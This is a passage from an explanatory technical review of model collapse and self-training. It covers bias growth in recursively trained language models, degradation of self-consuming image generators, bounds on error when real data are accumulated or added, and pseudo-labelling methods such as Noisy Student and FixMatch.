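When the model continued real openings, the gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over the five rounds. The errors followed existing stereotypes. The model increasingly favoured women when the correct answer was "nurse" and men when it was "professor". A separate measure of stereotyped associations doubled.

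When the model wrote from three examples, the gap rose from 13.2 to 18.8 by the second round and then fell to 13.5 by the fifth. The gap may have narrowed only because the model was making more mistakes about both men and women. Over the five rounds, its accuracy at choosing professions fell from 80% to 72%, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 42% to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

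The measures of bias also gave conflicting results. CrowS-Pairs is a test that pairs a stereotyped sentence with a near-identical alternative. The model that continued real openings rated the stereotyped sentence as more likely in 57.8% of pairs at the start, 61.3% after one round and 55.6% after five. By this measure, bias fell overall, even though the equal-opportunity gap grew.

Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear. The first round supports this, since the gap rose to 15.8 while the MMLU score barely changed, but by the second round MMLU had dropped by almost three points. They also cite falling perplexity, but they measured it on each round's own training data, so the fall mainly shows that the synthetic biographies had become more predictable.

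Restarting from a fixed model in every round and passing on only the text reduced the damage, and MMLU scores fell by only three to five points. The gap still ended at 17.9 or 18.9, depending on how the model wrote the biographies, so the text must have passed on much of the bias.

### Three loops for image generators

Image generators degrade in ways that people can often see. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, compared three kinds of training loop:

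- In the fully synthetic loop, every model after the first trains only on images from earlier models.
- In the synthetic augmentation loop, every model also trains on the same fixed set of real images.
- In the fresh data loop, every model also trains on new real images, much as developers do when they collect a new dataset from the web.

"Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD" coined the term Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, by analogy with mad cow disease. A training loop has this disorder if the expected distance between the generated images and the real ones keeps growing from one generation to the next. Because this definition of model collapse is based on distance, it covers loss of both quality and variety.

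The main experiments used StyleGAN2, which generated faces, and a diffusion model that drew handwritten digits. A diffusion model produces an image by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Each new generation of models started with fresh parameters.

In the fully synthetic loop, FID rose over five generations while precision and recall fell, so the images became less realistic and less varied. The faces developed a cross-hatched pattern that grew stronger with each generation. The digits were illegible by generation 10.

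The cross-hatching probably comes from the design of StyleGAN2. The first generator leaves a faint pattern on its faces that real photographs don't have. The next generator learns to reproduce the pattern, because it appears throughout the training data, and adds its own trace on top. If every generation copied the existing pattern fully and added the same amount again, the pattern would be nine times as strong by the ninth generation. Training on more generated faces wouldn't help, because they would all contain the same error.

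Keeping the full set of real faces slowed the decline but did not stop it. FID still rose, and the same pattern appeared, though more faintly. In this experiment the number of synthetic faces grew with every generation, so real faces made up a shrinking share of the training data.

Fresh real data stabilised the loop. When each generation of the digit model trained on 2,000 new real images and 2,000 synthetic ones, FID settled at the same level whether the first model had trained on 2,000 or 3,000 real images. In simulations with Gaussian models, a modest amount of synthetic data improved the final result, but too much made it worse.

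### Choosing better-looking samples

People usually pick a generator's good images to publish, or use settings that produce more typical images. StyleGAN2's truncation setting pulls faces towards the average, and the guidance setting in diffusion models makes images fit their label more closely. Alemohammad and colleagues treated all of these as sampling bias and described its strength by a number λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 sampling is unbiased, and at λ = 0 the generator produces only its most typical images.

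With a sampling bias of λ = 0.7 for faces and 0.5 for digits, precision rose instead of falling. Recall fell faster than without the bias, and FID still got worse. The digits stayed legible, but the samples of each digit came to look alike.

A Gaussian model explains why quality and variety part ways. Suppose that each generation draws n samples with λ times the current variance and fits the next Gaussian to them. The expected variance after t generations is then

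λ^t × original variance

At λ = 0.7, 17% of the variance remains after five generations and 3% after ten. Without sampling bias, the expected variance would stay constant.

The shrinking variance also limits how far the mean can drift. Each generation adds an error to the mean, and the expected square of that error is proportional to the variance of the samples, so later errors are much smaller than early ones. Added up over all generations, the expected squared drift is

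(λ / (1 − λ)) × original variance / n

With biased sampling at λ = 0.7 and 100 samples per generation, the typical drift is at most about 0.15 of the original standard deviation, whereas drift under unbiased sampling has no such limit. A biased loop therefore stays close to the centre of the real data, where images look convincing, but it covers less and less of the data around it.

A person who judges images one at a time could miss the problem, because every face may look good while the collection loses unusual faces, angles and lighting. Choosing images with a learned reward model adds that model's errors to this loss of variety.

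### Newer work on diffusion models

More recent experiments suggest that the type of image affects how a diffusion model fails. In *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026) retrained diffusion models from scratch on images the models had generated, using either handwritten digits or ImageNet-5, a small set of photographs of objects.

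The digits remained recognisable, but each class converged on a few templates. Within five generations, the photographs lost most of their recognisable content and became simple textures and blobs of colour. Vats and colleagues attribute the difference to compressibility, meaning how simply a model can represent the data. Digits vary in fewer ways than photographs, so a model can lose a lot of detail and still draw a legible digit.

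That explanation is plausible, but two datasets aren't enough to establish it. With the same number of samples, the first model probably also fits photographs less well than digits, so the photograph loop may have started with larger errors.

A loop can also stabilize without recovering. Vats and colleagues measured FID between neighbouring generations and between each generation and the original data. In the digit model that received class labels, both measures eventually levelled off: the images had stopped changing but remained far from the originals. Without labels, the digit model was still drifting after 100 generations.

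Image generators trained on their own output may also shift from generalising (making new images) to memorising (reproducing images from their training set). *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) cites research on how selecting training data by its entropy affects this shift. Self-training might encourage memorising because, as the synthetic images become less varied, the model has fewer distinct images to learn and can copy them more easily.

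A neural network that memorised its training images would behave much like the simple resampling model. If a generator only copied its training images at random, and each generation produced as many images as it learned from, about 63% of the original images would survive the first generation, 47% the second and 27% the fifth.

Zhang and colleagues asked whether researchers can predict the loss of a rare group of images without running the whole loop many times. They considered a training set of 128 images, some real and some from the previous model, over six generations. Luck matters a great deal in such a small set. If a group makes up 5% of the real data, a random set contains about six of its images on average, but there is an 11% chance that it contains three or fewer.

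Their method separates this luck from the model's behaviour. They first train many models for one generation on sets with different numbers of rare images, and record how often each model produces the rare group. They then calculate the probability of every possible number of rare images in the next training set, counting those in the real data, the unchanged synthetic images, and any synthetic images to which they have added noise. Repeating the calculation six times gives the risk that the model will produce the group less than half as often as it should.

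Counting all the images in a rare group can hide the loss of its most typical members. In an experiment with Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing and accessories, the rare group was bags. After six generations, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share. Noise had made real bags less typical while pushing other items into the bag category.

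In tests on simple two-dimensional data, the predicted risks were off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points for nine of ten types of model. The average error was 16.4 points for the tenth, a standard version of the diffusion method DDIM, whose behaviour changed from one generation to the next. The prediction method assumes that a model responds to a given training set the same way in every generation, so it fails when that response changes. It also works only for rare groups that someone has named in advance.

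## How keeping or adding real data limits the damage

In most of the experiments described so far, each generation of models learned only from synthetic data. But developers rarely throw away their old training data, and web datasets keep gaining new human-made material. The old data and the new material both limit the degradation, but researchers disagree about how much, partly because they measure it against different baselines.

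### Replacing and accumulating data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of building the training set. With replacement, each generation trains only on the newest synthetic data, while with accumulation it trains on the original real data plus all the synthetic data produced so far. If each generation adds as much synthetic data as there was real data originally, the real share under accumulation is 1/n in generation n, so it shrinks towards zero even though all the real data is kept.

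They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These stories still count as real data here because they are what the models have to match. Each model then generated a new dataset as large as the original. The table gives the loss on held-out stories, measured as the logarithm of perplexity; lower is better.

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulated | Generation 4, replaced |
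|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (9M) | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| GPT-2 (9M), temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2 (12M) | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2 (42M) | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2 (126M) | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Replacing the old data with synthetic data raised the loss in every case, and much faster at low sampling temperature. Dataset size doesn't explain why replacing data did worse than accumulating it. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the old data with a synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one, the small GPT-2 model's loss still rose from 1.82 to 2.18.

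Under accumulation, the loss fell slightly even though the synthetic stories contain no new information about the real ones. The likely reason is longer training. Each model made one pass through its data, so a dataset four times as large meant four times as many updates. Extra passes through real stories had a similar effect. With a fifth of the data, three passes instead of one cut the first model's loss from 2.56 to 1.99.

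Accumulation worked less well for images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, on photographs of celebrities. Under replacement, all the generated faces eventually looked alike. Under accumulation, the test error still rose, though much more slowly, and details such as glasses mostly disappeared.

### Why accumulated errors stay bounded

Linear regression shows where the difference comes from. Suppose that a label y depends on d inputs x through

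y = x · w* + noise

where the noise has variance σ². The first model estimates the coefficients w* by least squares from T real examples. In each later generation, the inputs stay the same, and the previous model supplies new labels with fresh noise.

Fitting a single batch of labels recovers the coefficients that produced them, plus an error e. The errors of different generations are uncorrelated and average zero. If the inputs are independent with unit variance, each error has the expected squared size

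V = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

Under replacement, generation n starts from the previous estimate and adds its own error, so

ŵₙ = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ

The errors simply add up, and after n generations the expected squared error is n × V.

Under accumulation, all batches share the same inputs, so the fit to the whole pool is the average of the n separate fits. The first n − 1 of these average to ŵₙ₋₁, and the newest is ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ. Hence

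ŵₙ = [(n − 1)ŵₙ₋₁ + ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ] / n = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n

The new error enters at 1/n of its size and adds only V/n² to the expected squared error. The total is

V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < V × π²/6

Since π²/6 is about 1.645, the error never reaches 1.65 times that of the first model, however many generations follow.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered replacement with a growing dataset, in which generation n trains on n × T fresh synthetic examples. Generation n then adds V/n to the expected squared error instead of V/n², and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The table compares the expected squared errors, with the first model's error set to 1. The last row assumes that T is much larger than d.

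| Training data | Generation 10 | Generation 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced, constant size | 10 | 100 |
| Replaced, growing size | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Accumulated | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| As much data as accumulated, but all real | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, proved that the same bound holds for exponential families when samples are large, a result that also covers logistic regression. Under this bound, the accumulated data are always worth at least 61% of the original real data used alone. Training on a fixed-size random subset of the pool takes less compute but gave a larger error in their simulations. The error seemed to level off, but they could not rule out slow growth.

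Accumulation can limit the damage, but it can't produce a true gain without new real data. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, proved that, for convex losses, every method that learns from model-made data can be replaced by one that uses only the original real data and does at least as well on average. The replacement averages the first method's results over all the synthetic datasets that the original data could have led to.

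The π²/6 bound also depends on errors that average zero. Suppose instead that every model shifts its output by the same small amount b. Under replacement, the shift reaches (n − 1) × b in generation n. Under accumulation it is

b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

which comes to 1.9b after ten generations and 4.2b after a hundred, and has no upper limit. A systematic error of this kind could explain why the autoencoders kept getting worse.

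### Fresh real data in unlabelled batches

Web datasets also gain new real data, but it is mixed with synthetic data that is hard to identify. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) asked how much new real data a model needs when the two kinds cannot be separated. They used a Gaussian model fitted to all the data gathered so far. Each new batch mixes real samples with samples from the latest model, and the fit does not distinguish between them.

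Let r_t be the real fraction of batch t, and s_t the batch's share of the whole pool once it has joined. Turgeman and Tirer proved that the model recovers the true distribution exactly when

r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + r₃s₃ + … = ∞

Each term is the share of the pool that consists of newly added real data.

The error in the mean shows why. If the current estimate is off by δ, the old pool is off by δ too, and so, on average, are the new synthetic samples. Only the new real samples are centred correctly. After the batch joins the pool, the expected error is therefore

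(1 − r_t s_t) × δ

Over many batches, these factors shrink the original error to zero if and only if the terms r_t s_t sum to infinity. Each batch also adds sampling noise, but the total noise is limited when data accumulate, and later real data shrink it in the same way.

With equal batches, s_t is about 1/t. Consider two real fractions that both fall towards zero:

- If r_t = 1/log t, the terms are 1/(t log t). Their sum grows like log log t, which has no limit, so the model recovers the true distribution.
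- If r_t = 1/t, the terms are 1/t², which have a finite sum, so recovery fails. From the second batch onwards, the factors 1 − 1/t² multiply to 1/2, so on average half of the first model's error in the mean never goes away.

The error can still shrink extremely slowly. With r_t = 1/log t, it shrinks roughly like 1/log t, so the error remaining after 100 generations doesn't halve until about generation 10,000, and doesn't halve again until about generation 100 million.

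When the share of real data falls as 1/t, training on the unlabelled pool fails because synthetic samples dilute the real ones too quickly, not because there are too few real samples. With batches of 1,000, the first 1,000 generations contain about 7,500 real samples, and the number grows without limit. A model trained only on the real samples would eventually recover the true distribution.

Discarding old data can therefore help if the new batches are large enough. Bakshi and Chakraborty studied a simple next-word model that trains only on the newest batch, so s_t, that batch's share of the training pool, is always 1. A real fraction of 1/t is then enough for recovery if the batch size grows like t². When they accumulated the data instead, recovery failed in simulations even with batches growing like t³, because the newest batch's share still fell in proportion to 1/t.

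With batches of constant size, discarding old data leaves a permanent error. For a constant real fraction r and large batches, Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula puts it at about

1 / (1 − (1 − r)²)

times the first model's squared error. That is 1.3 times at r = 0.5 and 5.3 times at r = 0.1.

### When most of each batch is synthetic

Under accumulation, any constant real fraction r above zero meets Turgeman and Tirer's criterion, but its size determines how fast the model improves. With equal batches, the factors 1 − r/t multiply to roughly t^(−r), so the squared error inherited from earlier models falls like t^(−2r). Sampling noise falls no faster than 1/t, the rate for purely real data, and the total squared error falls at the slower of these two rates.

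If more than half of each batch is real, the inherited error falls faster than the noise, so the model improves at the same rate as it would on real data alone, though its error is larger by a constant factor. If less than half is real, the inherited error dominates. When a tenth of each batch is real (r = 0.1), halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data, and at r = 0.01 it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much.

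The error can also rise before it falls. In an example that began with 20 real samples and added 10 per generation, 90% of them synthetic, the squared error of the mean first grew by 25%.

These rates show when synthetic data are worth trying to detect. If most new data are real, even perfect detection improves accuracy only by a limited factor. But Turgeman and Tirer calculate that when the pool has a million samples and 90% to 95% of each batch is synthetic, removing the synthetic samples would increase the effective sample size about a thousandfold.

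Recovery at any constant fraction again requires errors that average out. If every model shifts its output by b, the estimate settles where the pull of the real data balances the shift, at an error of

b × (1 − r) / r

This comes to 0.11b when 90% of each batch is real and 9b when 10% is real. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in diffusion models, whose samples stayed stable over repeated training with 90% fresh data but gradually dispersed with 10%. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that truncation, a systematic source of error, is enough by itself to cause progressive drift even with a constant share of fresh data.

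### A test on photographs

Turgeman and Tirer tested their predictions with a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The first model trained on 5,000 real images and had an FID of 33.8. Each of the next eight generations added 5,000 images to the pool, with real and generated images mixed in constant proportions and without labels. The table shows the results after nine generations and the FID of a model trained only on the real images in the pool.

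| Synthetic share of each new batch | Real images in final pool | Final FID | FID with real images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45,000 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 25% | 35,000 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 75% | 15,000 | above 27 | 13.8 |
| 100% | 5,000 | 39.7 | 33.8 |

As predicted, some fresh real data was enough to improve on the first model, and without any, the model got worse. Removing the synthetic images would have helped far more when they made up 75% of the training images than when they made up 25%.

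The 75% run fits the theory less well. The theory predicts slow but continuing improvement, but FID fell to 27.0 by the third generation and was no better at the end, although the pool had gained another 7,500 real photographs. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that their simple training method or small model may be responsible. From the fourth generation of this run, they also switched from training each model from scratch to continuing to train the previous one at a lower learning rate. The stall could come from that change or from systematic errors like the shift above, and one run per setting isn't enough to tell which.

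### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse*. They argue that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, by which they mean that larger training sets eventually stop improving the model.

They also analysed linear regression, but with a single round of training on mixed data. A fraction p of the examples has labels from the wrong coefficients, w* + δ. The quality of these synthetic data is c², the average squared difference that δ makes to a label. With unlimited data, least squares settles on the average of the two sets of coefficients, w* + pδ, so a squared error of p²c² remains. With n examples and d much smaller than n,

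error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

More data shrink the first term but not the second.

The 1% claim is correct, but at p = 0.01 the error floor is only c²/10,000. If c² equals the noise variance σ², sampling error exceeds this floor until there are 10,000 examples per input variable. At p = 0.5 the floor is c²/4, and sampling error falls to that level with four examples per input variable.

The floor exists because the quality of the synthetic data never changes. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, each batch comes from the latest model, so the samples improve with the model and the floor disappears. Dohmatob and colleagues found something similar when they kept half of the training set real and repeatedly regenerated the synthetic half from the newest model. The error again fell at the normal rate as the dataset grew, but it stayed higher than the error from training on the real half alone.

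The papers also use different baselines:

| Analysis | Source of synthetic data | What grows | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Each new model | Generations | The first model | Error less than 1.65 times as large |
| Turgeman and Tirer | Each new model, mixed with fresh real data | Generations | The true distribution | Error vanishes if the fresh real shares sum to infinity |
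| Dohmatob and colleagues | One source of constant quality | Examples | As much data, all real | Error stops falling at p²c² |

The results are therefore compatible. In the regression example, ten generations of accumulation leave an error 1.55 times that of the first model, a mild loss. Ten batches of real data would have reduced the error to 0.1 times that of the first model, so the error with accumulation is about 15 times the error with real data alone.

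Experiments with neural networks only partly support the floor. Dohmatob and colleagues saw clear plateaus in small networks trained on handwritten digits. In GPT-2 models trained on children's stories, they found that synthetic data slowed improvement but saw no plateau, though they expected one with more data.

### Eight definitions and one disputed curve

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differing definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues collected eight, and the table applies each one to accumulation without new real data.

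| Model collapse means that … | Does it happen under accumulation? |
|---|---|
| Average loss on real data rises catastrophically | No in the regression model |
| Average loss is higher than with real data alone | Yes in the regression model |
| Average loss grows without limit | No, if errors average zero |
| Variance shrinks towards zero | No in the linear models that Dey and Donoho analysed |
| Loss no longer falls with more data as it would with real data | Yes in the regression model, where it stops falling |
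| Whole groups of real data disappear or blend together | Unclear |
| Rare cases disappear | Partly: the autoencoders rarely generated glasses |
| The model produces things that real data would never contain | Unclear |

The last three answers are the least certain. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that research comparing replacement with accumulation has focused on average loss.

Whether keeping real data prevents collapse can depend on how collapse is defined. When Alemohammad and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on a fixed set of real faces and a growing set of synthetic ones, FID roughly doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They concluded that a fixed set of real data only delays an inevitable decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same curve that accumulating data avoids collapse. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Alemohammad's group counted any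 increase in error as collapse, while Gerstgrasser's group counted only an increase without limit.

The curve can't settle the question under the second definition, because a few generations aren't enough to distinguish a plateau from very slow growth. In the example of a constant shift b, accumulation adds 0.5b in the second generation, 0.2b in the fifth and 0.01b in the hundredth, so the curve keeps rising even though it soon looks flat.

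*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) names two of these outcomes. Degradation is "mitigated" if performance levels off below that of the first model, and "prevented" if it never falls below that level. Matching a model trained on real data alone is a stricter test than either. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the run with 25% synthetic images prevented degradation, since its FID improved from 33.8 to 13.5. Training on its real images alone would have given a better FID of 10.3.

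## Pseudo-labels in image classification

A pseudo-label is a class that a model assigns to an unlabelled image and that the next round of training treats as true. The images are real and the model produces only the labels, unlike in the loops described so far, where models generated the training text or images.

Drift is easier to reverse when the images are real and only the labels come from a model. The model can only mislabel a rare kind of image or leave it out, and the next model can label it again, whereas under resampling that kind of image can vanish from the data permanently. Unlabelled photographs are also new real data, so Bakshi and Chakraborty's proof that model-made data cannot produce a true gain does not apply. Similar images usually belong to the same class, and a model can use this to correct some of its mistakes.

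### The basic algorithm

Pseudo-labelling usually has four steps:

1. Train a model on the labelled images.
2. Use it to predict a class for every unlabelled image.
3. Keep the predictions whose probability exceeds a threshold.
4. Train on the labelled and pseudo-labelled images together, then return to step 2.

The general idea goes back to at least 1965, but *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) credits Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, with first applying it to deep learning for images. Lee's network relabelled the unlabelled images at every update and had no threshold. Instead, Lee controlled how much the pseudo-labels counted:

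loss = loss on labelled images + α × loss on pseudo-labelled images

The weight α stayed at zero for the first 100 epochs (passes through the data), while the network's predictions were still poor, and then rose steadily to 3 by epoch 600.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, training with pseudo-labels reduced the error rate from 21.89% to 16.15% with 100 labelled images and from 3.72% to 2.80% with 3,000. But Lee used another 1,000 labelled images to choose the training settings, so the first result depended on far more than 100 labels. Lee also showed that the method makes predictions on unlabelled images more certain, which links it to entropy minimisation.

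### Noise and the student

In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019), Xie, Luong and colleagues applied the method to 300 million unlabelled images. A "teacher" network labelled the images, and a "student" network at least as large trained on both these images and ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The student then became the next teacher.

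Xie and colleagues used the teacher to label clean images, then trained the student to reproduce those labels from distorted images, with parts of its network randomly switched off. The student had to give the same answer for many versions of an image, which favours features that survive the distortion. Without this noise, a student that copied the teacher's probabilities exactly would have nothing left to learn from the unlabelled images.

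They tested this with a mid-sized network and 130 million pseudo-labelled images:

| Training | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 84.0% |
| Student with noise | 85.1% |
| Student without image distortion | 84.6% |
| Student without any noise | 84.3% |
| Noise in both student and teacher | 84.4% |

Noise accounted for most of the gain, and it helped only when the teacher labelled clean images.

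The largest network reached 85.5% accuracy without pseudo-labels, then 87.6%, 88.1% and 88.4% over three rounds of self-training. The first round used a smaller network as the teacher. The third round used twice as many unlabelled images per labelled image as the second, so repetition alone may not explain the last improvement.

Xie and colleagues also filtered and balanced the student's training images. They dropped images with a confidence below 0.3 and gave every class 130,000 images, keeping those with the highest confidence in large classes and duplicating images in small ones. Only 81 million of the resulting 130 million images were distinct. This balancing suited ImageNet, whose classes are similar in size, and mattered more for small networks than for large ones.

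### FixMatch and the confidence threshold

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, used a single network that labels images and learns from them in the same step. For each unlabelled image, the network first predicts a class from a weakly distorted copy, which is only shifted or flipped. If the highest probability is at least 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label. The network then learns to predict it from a strongly distorted copy of the same image:

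loss = −log p(pseudo-label | strongly distorted image)

Images whose predictions fall below the confidence threshold add nothing to the loss. Few images pass early in training, and more do as the network improves, so FixMatch doesn't need to gradually raise the weight on the pseudo-label loss as Lee did.

On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, FixMatch reached 94.93% accuracy with 250 labelled images and 88.61% with 40. Plain pseudo-labelling reached about 50% with 250. Lowering FixMatch's confidence threshold added more images to training but also more wrong labels, and a low enough threshold reduced accuracy by over 1.5 percentage points. Raising the threshold to 0.99 did little harm, so the accuracy of the pseudo-labels mattered more than their number in this experiment.

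The threshold alone did not keep training stable. When Sohn and colleagues replaced the strong distortion with a weak one, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. When they used strong distortion for labelling as well, training diverged early.

Accuracy also depends on which images are labelled at the start. With one labelled image per class, it ranged from 49% to 85%, depending on the images and the run. Choosing highly typical images gave a median of 78%, while choosing outliers left the network at 10%. The algorithm and the unlabelled images were the same in both cases, but a network that starts with a poor model of each class produces labels that cannot correct its errors.

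### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is a model's tendency to become more confident in its own wrong labels when it trains on them. Suppose a network gives an image of a cat a 60% probability of being a dog, and "dog" becomes the pseudo-label. Training raises the score for "dog" in proportion to 1 − 0.6, just as it would if the label were correct. Only training on other images can push the prediction back towards "cat".

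Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) measured confirmation bias on CIFAR-10 in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. They labeled each image with the network's full set of class probabilities and updated these labels after every epoch. As training went on, the network became much more certain of its wrong predictions.

They tried two remedies. The first, mixup, discourages extreme confidence by blending pairs of images and their labels, so that a picture made of 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label with the same proportions. They also put at least 16 labelled images in every batch of 100. With only 500 labelled images in the whole dataset, a random batch would contain about one. The table gives the error rates.

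| Training | 500 labelled images | 4,000 labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labels | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| Both | 13.68% | 6.90% |

Networks trained only on the labelled images had error rates of 43.64% with 500 labels and 19.26% with 4,000. These networks were tested on a different split and used stronger augmentation (more random changes to the images), so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that plain pseudo-labels made the network worse when it started with 500 labels and better with 4,000.

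The remedies worked better for some networks than for others. With 500 labels, a different network design still had an error rate of 29.50% with both remedies, and reached 10.94% only with further random changes to its images and connections. Arazo and colleagues also penalised the network for assigning too many images to one class. This penalty assumed that all classes were equally common, which was true of their data but often isn't in practice.

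### What happens to a rare class

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 unlabelled images belong to a rare class. A model labels 60 of them correctly, labels the other 40 as common, and mislabels 18 common images as rare. Its overall error rate is only 5.8%, but the rare class makes up 10% of the images and 7.8% of the labels, and 18 of the 78 rare labels (23%) are wrong.

The effect of a second round depends on how the next model treats these errors. If it memorises the labels, only its confidence changes. If it makes new errors at the same rates, it keeps 60% of the 78 rare labels and relabels as rare 2% of the 922 images labelled common. This gives about 65 rare labels, of which 37 are correct.

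A model that relies on similarity between images can do better. Suppose that the first model's errors are scattered at random, and that the second model gives each image the most common label among nine similar images of the same true class. If 60% of the rare class is labelled correctly, a rare image has a 73% chance of getting the right label, which happens when at least five of its nine neighbours have it. A common image almost never has five neighbours wrongly labelled as rare.

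| | Images labelled rare | Rare images found | Wrong share of rare labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| First round | 78 | 60 | 23% |
| Second round, labels memorised | 78 | 60 | 23% |
| Second round, fresh errors | 65 | 37 | 44% |
| Second round, labels from neighbours | 73 | 73 | 0% |

If the fresh errors continue, the rare class's share settles at 4.8%, and common and rare images eventually become equally likely to get the rare label. If the neighbours continue to correct errors, about 94 of the 100 rare images have the rare label after a third round. The number of rare labels falls in the second round in both cases, so a shrinking class does not by itself show that the labels are getting worse.

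A vote among neighbouring images can correct wrong pseudo-labels only if the errors are scattered. If 40 mislabelled images are all night-time photographs that mostly resemble each other, most of their neighbours have the wrong label too, and the vote keeps it. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a similar tension between removing noise from labels and forgetting the signal in them.

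A confidence threshold can shrink the rare class further. If 90% of the images labelled common pass the threshold but only half of those labelled rare do, the rare class's share of the training labels falls from 7.8% to 4.5%. The images are all real, but the filter has changed the proportions of each kind in the next model's training data.

### When self-training corrects its labels

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) proves that, under certain conditions, a student can be more accurate than the pseudo-labels it was trained on. For each image x, let B(x) be the set of all images within a small distance of some augmented version of x. Two images are neighbours if their B sets overlap. For a set of images V, let N(V) be the set of all neighbours of images in V, and let Pᵢ(V) be the share of class i that V contains.

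The first condition is expansion. It requires that every sufficiently small set of images within a class has a much larger set of neighbours in that class:

Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min(c × Pᵢ(V), 1)

for every V with Pᵢ(V) ≤ a. Here a is the highest share of wrong pseudo-labels in any class. This share must be below 1/3, and c must be greater than 3. In the result below, c is also capped at 1/a.

The second condition, separation, is that small changes to an image rarely change its true class. Let μ be an upper limit on the share of images x for which B(x) contains an image with a different true class from x.

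The student must also be consistent. Let R be the share of images for which its own prediction changes somewhere in B(x). Training minimises

(c + 1)/(c − 1) × disagreement with the pseudo-labels + 2c/(c − 1) × R

Wei and colleagues proved that the best student then satisfies

student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × pseudo-label error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

If c = 5, for example, the student makes at most half as many errors as the pseudo-labels, plus 2.5μ.

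To see why, suppose that 20% of a class has wrong labels and c = 5. By expansion, the neighbours of those images cover the whole class. A perfectly consistent student that kept all the wrong labels would have to mislabel the whole class. It would then disagree with the 80% of labels that are correct. A student that corrected the errors would disagree with only the other 20%, so training favours the correction.

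The limit of 1/3 comes from the same formula. At c = 3, the factor 2/(c − 1) equals 1, so the bound no longer guarantees any improvement. In the rare-class example, the overall error rate is only 5.8%, but 40% of the rare images have wrong labels, so the theorem does not apply. Correction is still possible, as the vote among neighbours showed.

Expansion fails when the wrongly labelled images form an isolated group, like the night-time photographs. Stronger augmentation can connect such a group to the rest of its class by giving each image more neighbours. This may partly explain why FixMatch collapsed with weak distortion, although that experiment did not measure expansion.

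Separation fails when classes overlap or when augmentation changes what an image shows. Sohn and colleagues flipped images horizontally in every dataset except the one containing house numbers, where a mirrored digit may not be a valid digit. Stronger augmentation can therefore improve expansion but worsen separation.

Even when both conditions hold, the theorem describes the best possible student, which actual training may not find. It also assumes that the student learns from every pseudo-label, without a confidence threshold. Expansion must hold for all images that could occur, because the images in any real training set are too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues found neighbouring images among the outputs of an image generator, which makes expansion plausible for photographs but doesn't measure c for a particular dataset.

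### Pretrained vision models

Most of the results above come from networks trained from scratch. Many current classifiers start from a model already trained on millions of images, so they can reach much higher accuracy with only a few labels. *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tests whether pseudo-labels still help such models. It uses CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone.

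The table gives average accuracy over six datasets, each with two amounts of labelled data. All these runs used LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a network and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Training | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 55.7% | 56.0% |
| FixMatch | 53.7% | 47.6% |
| The model's own pseudo-labels | 54.7% | 52.9% |
| Pseudo-labels pooled from four models | 60.5% | 61.2% |

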